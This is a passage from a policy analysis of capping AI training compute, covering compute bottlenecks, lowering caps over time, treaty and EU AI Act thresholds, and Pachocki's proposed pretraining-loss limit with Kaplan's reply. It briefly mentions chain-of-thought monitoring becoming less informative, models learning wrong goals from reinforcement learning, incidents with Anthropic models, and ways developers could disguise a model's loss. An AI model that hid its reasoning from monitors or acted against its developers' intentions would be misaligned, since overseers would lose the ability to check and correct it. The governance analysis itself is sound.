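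### How much compute past discoveries took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Barnett used past innovations to test whether a shortage of compute for experiments would protect the cap. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of these models. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some papers gave too little information for one figure or the other.

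| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original paper | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the standard architecture | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps a model's internal values in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | negligible | 50 |
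| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Many of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them in a few training steps. The check may still require a large cluster, as with ZeRO.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a hardware limit of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures.

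These results use the total compute of all the runs in a paper, so a cap on individual runs would have ruled out even fewer innovations. The lowest proposed cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, is about a thousand times GPT-2's training compute. On this evidence, even the lowest proposed cap would have prevented few of the discoveries behind today's models.

The count weights every innovation equally. The transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be the largest source of efficiency gains, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with less than a tenth of an H100's speed. Both of Barnett's strict limits would have allowed it. But the nine innovations with negligible operations probably matter little for a cap counted in FLOP, because they mainly save time or memory. If they are in the half that Barnett found an allowance at GPT-2's level would have permitted, that allowance would have ruled out about two thirds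 of the other 27. A strict limit on total operations may therefore protect a cap better than his headline figure suggests.

Published papers also leave out failed experiments, early exploration and most of the later work that shows a method works in large models, so Barnett's totals understate the compute the discoveries took. But researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise. Under a limit, they could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones early or let their chips run longer. In about three days, eight H100s at half speed would perform as many operations as GPT-2's training took. The catalogue also covers only pretraining methods that their inventors published.

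Barnett also compares each innovation with the whole allowance, but a real company would have to divide its allowance among many ideas, most of which would fail. A limit could therefore slow the company down a lot without making any single discovery impossible. However, companies do not depend only on their own discoveries. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and he suspects that even this share is too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

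### Whether experiments are becoming more expensive

A limit that at first allows most research could block more of it over time if later discoveries need more compute. Barnett found that the compute used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. The hardware's speed grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth.

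If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028, again leaving out the negligible ones, will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits around those levels may slow progress. Such limits would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

The trend shows how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Papers with larger clusters tended to report more operations, as one would expect if researchers use whatever hardware they have. The compute behind innovations also grew more slowly than the compute for the largest training runs, which grew about fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments do not have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, although the evidence is weak because the catalogue misses so much validation in large models.

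### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The catalogue also cannot show whether extra researchers could make up for missing experiments, for example by choosing better ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, address this with an economic model. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, K the compute used for research, and L the research labour of people and AI systems. Algorithms then improve at the rate

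dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here φ describes whether discoveries become easier or harder as methods improve, λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel, and θ sets the scale. F is research effort, which combines compute and labour:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The constant γ sets the weight of compute. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, now between labour and compute for experiments, an input Tadepalli's model leaves out. A fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort if σ is below 1, however much labour AI supplies, but not if σ is 1 or more.

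Research effort depends heavily on the size of σ. The table gives research effort as a multiple of today's, weighting compute and labour equally. The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes from Epoch AI.

| σ | 10x labour, same compute | 100x labour, same compute | 100x labour, a hundredth of the compute |
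|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 32 |

To estimate σ for AI research, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. In their model, a 1% rise in the ratio of wages to compute prices raises compute per employee by about σ%. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that AI did none of the research labour in that period.

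The first version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that compute and labor can easily replace each other. The estimate is high because companies bought far more compute per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to wages.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments,

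E = x × (research compute / training compute).

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Both versions start from the fact that wages became a smaller share of research spending. In the first version, companies spent relatively more on compute as it got cheaper, which suggests that they were replacing labour with it. The second version uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. On that measure, companies spent relatively more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

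It is unclear from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs that year. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over time. The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, just under the threshold below which fixed compute imposes a ceiling.

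Even the second version gives little reason to expect a shortage of compute to protect a cap on the size of each run. The number of full-size experiments depends on research compute divided by the size of the largest runs, and the cap shrinks those runs. If it reduces them from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same research compute allows 100 times as many full-size experiments. The shortage would then be of labour to design and interpret them, which AI assistants supply.

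### What the 2026 studies add

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They say the crucial unknown is whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. If so, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Under a cap that developers obey, the largest runs stop growing once they reach the limit, so experiments would no longer need more compute for this reason.

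Chan and colleagues also list ways around a shortage. Researchers might learn to predict large-scale results from smaller tests, make experiments more efficient with better software, switch to approaches that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. AI assistants could help with each, but nobody has measured by how much.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive. The paper proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, companies could vary AI labour instead of human labour. More cheaply still, they could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI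 development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes data on how the company allocates its compute. Similar figures for several companies and years could replace the assumption of a constant one-third ratio.

### How strict a limit would have to be

Unlike a limit on each run, a limit on total operations would make experiments scarce. Economic models often assume how much this would matter, because there is no good estimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress if the AI models helping with the research stay the same. Cotra's assumption that labour and compute contribute equally to research gives the same result. By this rule, a company with a quarter of its present research compute would progress half as fast. If every company slowed down this much, a cap with a thousandfold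 margin would last 7.7 years instead of 3.9, assuming efficiency would otherwise grow sixfold a year.

A limit set as a share of a company's compute allows more capabilities research as the company's total compute grows, unlike a fixed allowance in FLOP. Larsen and Dean propose limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute, and they roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if the limit began in January 2027. In their example, the share starts at 64 percent, so the limit cuts it a little more than fourfold. If a company's total compute doubles every six months, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, then after about a year 15 percent of the total will be as much compute as 64 percent was at the start.

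Under the same rule, a government would have to cut a leading company's research compute a hundredfold to slow its research to a tenth of its current pace. For OpenAI in 2024, that would have meant a limit of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a year, or about 1,600 H100s running at a fifth of full speed. Barnett's projections for 2028 give similar levels. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a limit would slow research dramatically only if it were far below the compute that leading companies now have.

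AI labour could offset even such a strict limit, because it takes little compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that a model writes about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP for that day's work. One percent of an allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for a million days of work. Reading long inputs would take more compute, but AI labour would still use little compared with experiments.

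If that labour were as good as a hundredfold increase in research staff, the last column of the table would apply. Research effort would fall to 5 percent of today's level if σ is 0.7, stay the same if σ is 1, and rise 32-fold if σ is 2.58. Whether a total limit slows research at all could therefore depend on σ, which nobody has measured well.

A hardware limit has the same weakness, and it also restricts only how fast a group can compute, not for how long. It would most hinder methods for coordinating large clusters, which are of little use to a developer who is allowed to train only small models. Scher and colleagues would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, and eight were enough for about half of Barnett's catalogue.

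A hundred groups with 10²⁵ FLOP a year each would together have about two thirds of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If they shared their results, much of the research that would otherwise be lost could continue, so a government would also have to limit their combined compute.

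## Lowering the cap over time

When better methods let developers do more with each operation, a government can respond by allowing fewer operations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for this in March 2023 in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, may use to train an AI system, and he wanted it lowered over the years to offset more efficient training algorithms. He gave no figure for the ceiling and no rule for lowering it, so later proposals have had to supply both.

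### How fast the cap has to fall

To keep legal models at the same level of capability, the cap has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If the cap starts at C₀ and efficiency grows g-fold a year, the cap after t years should be

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

The effective compute of the largest legal run, C(t) × gᵗ, then stays at C₀. With threefold annual gains, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two, and 10²² after 4.2. With tenfold annual gains, it would fall to 10²² in two years.

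A cap below about 10²² FLOP would be very hard to enforce. The table shows how long each proposed cap would take to fall that far. The last column assumes AI assistance doubles the pace of sixfold annual gains.

| Starting cap | 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year | 36x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10.5 years | 6.4 years | 5.0 years | 3.2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |
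| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

A higher starting cap takes longer to reach the bottom, but it does not give longer protection. Let F be the lowest cap that governments can enforce, and K the compute that the forbidden capability needs with today's methods. If governments lower the cap in step with efficiency until it reaches F, and then have to leave it there, a legal run can reach the capability after

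t = ln(K/F) / ln g

years. The starting cap does not appear in this formula, as long as it is below K. If K is 10²⁶ and F is 10²², the protection lasts 8.4 years at threefold gains and 5.1 years at sixfold, twice as long as with a cap fixed at 10²⁴. A cap that started at 10²² and stayed there would last just as long. Lowering the cap gradually lets people train more capable models in the meantime, but it leaves less room for error if K turns out to be smaller than expected.

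The right value of g is the one for runs about the size of the cap. Some methods save more compute in large runs and lose part of their advantage as the cap falls, so the cap could fall more slowly than efficiency rises at the frontier. At 1.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach found for very small models, a cap of 10²⁴ would take almost ten years to reach 10²².

### Where a cap stops being practical

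Very little hardware is enough to break a cap of 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, would pass it in about a week, and a single H100 would take about four months. MIRI chose 10²² FLOP as the threshold for monitoring, partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. A ban at the same level would start to affect university groups, small companies and hobbyists.

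Other limits would have to fall along with the cap. The largest unmonitored cluster that Scher and colleagues allow, 16 H100s, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would have to shrink the permitted cluster as fast as the cap to preserve that delay. The limit would fall to one H100 after 2.5 years with threefold annual gains, or after about a year and a half with sixfold gains. By the time the cap reached 10²² FLOP, the limit would be about a sixth of an H100, comparable to a high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight H100s, but MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 are probably too small to monitor reliably.

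Hidden clusters could raise the lowest enforceable cap above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives inspectors some chance of finding it during the run. It would reach 10²³ in 12 days and 10²² in little more than a day. If governments could not enforce a cap below 10²³, the 8.4 years of protection in the example above would shrink to 6.3.

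More intrusive monitoring could lower the limit again. Barnett suggests restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet providers look for traffic patterns typical of training spread over several sites, though he warns that a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

Lowering the cap would also ban familiar kinds of model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts more than 200 models trained with over 10²³ FLOP, up from two in 2017. The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues could exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the cap. This would make a low cap less disruptive, but the body would have to judge more and more exemptions as the cap fell.

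### Who decides on a cut

A fixed schedule needs the fewest decisions. Governments could agree at the start to cut the cap threefold every year, for example. Developers could plan around the dates, and nobody would have to measure efficiency. But if the cap falls s-fold a year while efficiency grows g-fold, the effective compute of the largest legal run is multiplied by g/s each year. If the cap falls threefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute doubles every year and reaches ten times its original level after 3.3 years. If those rates are reversed, it halves every year, so new models get steadily worse and developers have good reason to demand an end to the cuts.

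A formula that divides the starting cap by the measured gain in efficiency would avoid this mismatch, but the gain is hard to measure. After two years, a cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP if the official estimate of the gain was threefold a year, and to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP if it was sixfold. Both rates come from serious research, so governments would probably argue over the method before every cut. The companies with the best data would also have an incentive to understate their progress.

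A technical body with discretion could weigh several estimates and act on a warning before the statistics confirmed it. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, President Biden's executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce discretion to update the order's reporting threshold, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have given a new state office similar power. The article warns that legal definitions of emerging technologies have become useless or counterproductive when regulators failed to update them quickly. It suggests that regulators could change a threshold first and invite comments afterwards. It also favours reviews at fixed intervals, because a study found that American agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear timetable.

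The schedule and the technical body would work better together than either would alone. The schedule would keep the cap falling when officials were slow or divided, and the body could speed up the cuts after a breakthrough. Both could use a measured efficiency rate as one input among others.

### The draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft combines a low starting cap with monitoring and a technical body that can propose changes, but it has no automatic schedule for lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues put the cap slightly below the training compute of near-frontier 2025 models to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. They point to arms agreements that also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than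 four thousand nuclear warheads each.

Progress before the agreement starts would use up part of this buffer. MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one to two years after MIRI explained its thresholds. In that time, efficiency would rise three- to ninefold if it tripled each year, and six- to 36-fold if it grew sixfold each year. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a cap for the methods they expect on the starting date, or adjust the cap just before that date.

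Once the agreement is in force, the technical body would use training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to measure how fast methods are improving. Developers would give it copies of their models on request, during and after training, and it would evaluate them. Suppose a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP produces a certain test score, and a year later a run of 10²³ FLOP produces the same score. Efficiency has tripled in runs of that size, and the body can propose cutting the cap to a third of its level. Because these runs are near the size of the cap, the result would be more relevant than an estimate from much larger frontier models.

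However, runs in this range are allowed to use only approved methods, so monitoring them would not reveal what an unapproved method can do. Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring to keep the body only "somewhat" up to date. The range would also disappear if the cap fell to 10²² FLOP and the monitoring threshold stayed at that level. To keep the cap at a hundred times the threshold, inspectors would have to monitor runs from 10²⁰ FLOP upward, and a single H100 can finish a run of that size in little more than a day.

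In an emergency, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can lower the cap for thirty days without the executive council's approval. The council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve the change for it to last longer. The same power covers the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research.

With steady progress, efficiency would rise in thirty days by about 9 percent if it triples each year and 16 percent if it grows sixfold each year. The emergency power is therefore most useful after a sudden jump, such as the 7.2-fold gain from the transformer. If one government then refused to extend the cut, developers could return to runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can finish in 12 days. Only the list of approved methods would keep the new method out of those runs.

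The draft gives each council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether a member could use it to end an emergency cut before the thirty days are up. The draft also has no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue the cut after it lapses.

Other provisions make it easier to stop training than it would be under the voting rule alone. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every monitored run, so if only one government wants a lower cap, it can achieve nearly the same effect by refusing to approve the larger runs. The other government might retaliate by blocking runs, or leave the agreement. The technical body can also pause a run, or a class of runs, when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. Such a pause has no thirty-day limit, although a council member could presumably veto it.

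### The EU's power to change its threshold

The EU's AI Act already has a procedure for changing a compute threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and it triggers extra duties rather than a ban. The Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

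The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. It must first consult experts from each member state, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three (*Article 97 exercise of the delegation*). If neither objects, the change takes effect. By contrast, an emergency cut under the draft by Scher and colleagues lapses unless both governments approve it. But the European procedure is much slower. At sixfold annual gains, efficiency would rise about 2.4-fold during a six-month objection period.

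The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among those priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵ FLOP as of July 27, 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models was due to begin on August 2.

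By April, the threshold reflected technology that was two and a half years old. If efficiency rose three- to sixfold a year, it would have grown roughly 16- to 88-fold in that time. If the threshold had been a cap, the models it allowed would have improved accordingly.

Europe has also faced pressure to raise its threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing one within months. The European Commission says that an update should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". Doing that means raising the threshold as training runs grow, whereas a cap meant to hold capability steady has to be lowered. An agreement that lets officials change a cap should therefore specify what the changes are for, because officials could otherwise use the same power to relax it.

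### Late cuts, old models and repeated consent

Officials may learn about progress long after it happens. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and officials act on information that is d years old, the largest legal run has gᵈ times the intended effective compute. With sixfold annual gains, a one-year delay allows six times the intended amount. Such delays are plausible, since OpenAI's loss record showed little evidence in 2025 of the gains that appeared in 2026.

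A large buffer can absorb some delay. If the forbidden capability needs 100 times the compute that the cap allows, the buffer would cover a one-year delay with gains of sixfold a year, plus a further sudden gain of up to about 16-fold. But nobody knows how large the buffer is. A default schedule helps because it lowers the cap without waiting for evidence. Secrecy is also harder in monitored runs, since developers have to show inspectors their code and data. A secret method is more dangerous in runs below 10²² FLOP or on hidden clusters, and lowering the cap does little to address either.

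A cut also applies only to future training, so models that developers trained legally before it remain in use. This is not a problem if every cut comes on time, because none of those models exceeds the capability level the cap was meant to hold. After a late cut, a dangerous model may already exist, and a government cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Barnett describes a fallback in which inspectors verify that chips run only approved models, but this would require monitoring even small clusters. A cut that comes too early delays some benefits, but governments can reverse it, so it makes sense to err on the early side.

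Old models can also improve through further training, which the draft limits separately to 10²³ FLOP. Governments would have to lower this limit too, because post-training methods become more efficient. It starts below the main cap, so it would reach 10²² FLOP sooner, after 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold each year.

The need for fresh consent is a harder problem, because a cap that has to fall every year gives each government a regular opportunity to demand concessions or block the next cut. The naval and nuclear treaties are only a partial precedent, because their parties agreed on specific limits in advance and did not have to keep tightening them as the technology improved. Governments could reduce the problem by approving a schedule once and requiring consensus to stop a cut rather than to make one. Neither the United States nor China could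 then block a scheduled cut alone. But either could still leave the agreement, and would have more reason to do so as the cuts began to affect ordinary research and business.

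## Capping effective compute or a measured property of the model

A cap on raw compute has to keep falling because it doesn't account for how much each operation achieves. Under a cap on effective compute, a developer that doubled its efficiency could use only half as many operations, without any government having to vote on a cut. Other proposals limit the trained model's loss or its test scores, which also reflect better methods. Inspectors would find all of these harder to measure than the number of operations.

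### How a cap on effective compute would work

A regulator chooses a reference method, a published training recipe with a fixed architecture, data and procedure. It trains models of several sizes with this recipe, gives them all the same test and fits a curve of test results against training compute. A developer then trains a few small models with its own method. The regulator uses the curve to find how much compute the reference method would have needed to match their results, and divides that by the compute the developer used to get the developer's efficiency. The effective compute of a planned run is its number of operations multiplied by this efficiency. Under a cap of 10²⁵ effective FLOP, a developer five times as efficient as the reference could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

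A training run's effective compute depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP an early transformer is 352 times as efficient as the older LSTM design. A transformer run of that size therefore counts as 1.3 × 10²² effective FLOP if the reference is the transformer, and as about 4.6 × 10²⁴ if it is the LSTM. The regulator couldn't correct for this at every size by setting the cap 352 times as high if the LSTM is the reference, because the ratio grows with compute. Five years of training larger transformers, with no other change, could raise the official efficiency more than 11-fold against the LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary transformer. A recent reference would distort the measure less, but it would also become outdated, and replacing it would reopen the argument over where to set the cap.

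The choice of test matters as much. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, has about the same pretraining loss as its predecessor GPT-4o, so a regulator who tested by loss would assign both the same effective compute. On AECI, Anthropic's capability index, o1 scores 15.5 points higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that better methods add about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's similar index each time they multiply efficiency by e (about 2.7). If a point is worth the same on both indexes, a regulator who tested by AECI would assign o1 about 11 times as much effective compute as GPT-4o, since e^(15.5/6.5) ≈ 11.

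Small test runs can also give the wrong efficiency for a large run, because the gain from some improvements depends on scale. A developer might measure the gain from mixture of experts at 10²⁰ FLOP and then plan a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. With Davidson's invented figures, the developer would declare 1.1 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, but the true figure would be 4 × 10²⁵. If the cap were 2 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP, the regulator would approve a run at twice the limit.

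Even a careful measurement of effective compute has a wide margin of error if it is based on loss. On the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, ten times as much compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, the part that training can remove. A 5 percent error in the reducible loss therefore changes the estimate of effective compute by about 70 percent.

Once a run has ended, the regulator can check it against the cap without multiplying compute by efficiency. It trains the reference once, with as much compute as the cap allows, and records the test result. Any model that does better has exceeded the cap. A cap on effective compute is thus a limit on a test result, expressed in FLOP, and measuring efficiency is needed only to predict that result before a run.

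In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also committed to testing them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Using effective compute to trigger tests is less demanding than using it as a cap, because an error delays a test somewhat rather than allowing a forbidden model. By 2026, Anthropic was tracking progress through benchmark scores. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it introduced a capability index in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

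### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

The leading practical substitute for effective compute is pretraining loss, which developers already measure. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

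Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression of text, which is equivalent to better prediction. Loss would therefore track general intelligence "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A cap on loss has an advantage over a cap on operations because it stays just as strict for the base model (the model after pretraining) even if an AI assistant finds a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute.

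He expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At 0.69, the typical probability of the correct next token is 50 percent, compared with 47 percent for the OpenAI model at 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, and at that pace a developer would need five or six months to get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70.

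The proposal also follows from a worry Pachocki (2026) described in September in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they do not write out their reasoning, so monitors who read that reasoning learn less. He called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. The November proposal calls for commitments from developers but does not name anyone to judge whether they keep them.

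Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- Loss has no direct connection to evaluations that would tell a developer what to do.
- Loss misses progress outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, presumably the lowest loss that a model could reach.

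A limit on average loss per token would treat companies differently depending on how they split text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 words equally well. One company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and reports an average loss of 0.76 per token. The other splits it into 1,600 tokens and reports 0.62. A rule against losses below 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would leave Anthropic's models closer to the threshold. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would also have to use the same test text, since each now tests on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party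 could easily assemble a shared set.

The missing connection between loss and particular capabilities is harder to fix. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Larsen and colleagues do not consider this a serious objection, because they think companies should slow down now whatever the exact number is. The objection matters more for a lasting cap, because governments do not know what loss corresponds to an automated AI researcher.

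### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared losses with AECI scores for several models, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures.

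| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

The scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 span 22 points, although the models have almost the same loss. By the conversion used above, that range corresponds to about a 30-fold gain in efficiency. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

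These models come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved and its post-training improved a great deal, so the comparison shows the measure at its weakest and does not show that loss is unimportant.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his view that avoiding the limit this way would take almost no effort. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable.

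A developer could make this harder to notice. Suppose a model with a true log-perplexity of 0.68 moves 4 percent of the probability in every prediction to random tokens. Its loss rises by −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, to 0.72. The developer can filter out the random tokens whenever it runs the model. The measured loss would understate the model's ability by more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

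Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data. They could also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had disguised, which would probably undo the adjustment in this example. Larsen and colleagues are less sure about changes that have a legitimate use. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, could make it worse at predicting the next token even if the developer didn't intend to cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects it to be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

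The third objection is that if governments or agreements limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic rewards. It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of the recent incidents involving its models, according to 凤凰网科技.

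Kaplan and Pachocki therefore worry about different stages of training. Better pretraining can make a model's reasoning harder to see, while more reinforcement learning can teach it the wrong goals. Both concerns are reasonable, and together they are a reason not to limit just one stage. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already refers to "other measurements", so their positions are closer than they appear in the exchange.

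### How much models improve at a fixed loss

A loss limit would be of little use if post-training supplied nearly all further progress. At the end of November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated its share from models whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. For each he measured the loss of the underlying base model and looked up the finished model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. He then fitted the formula

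score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

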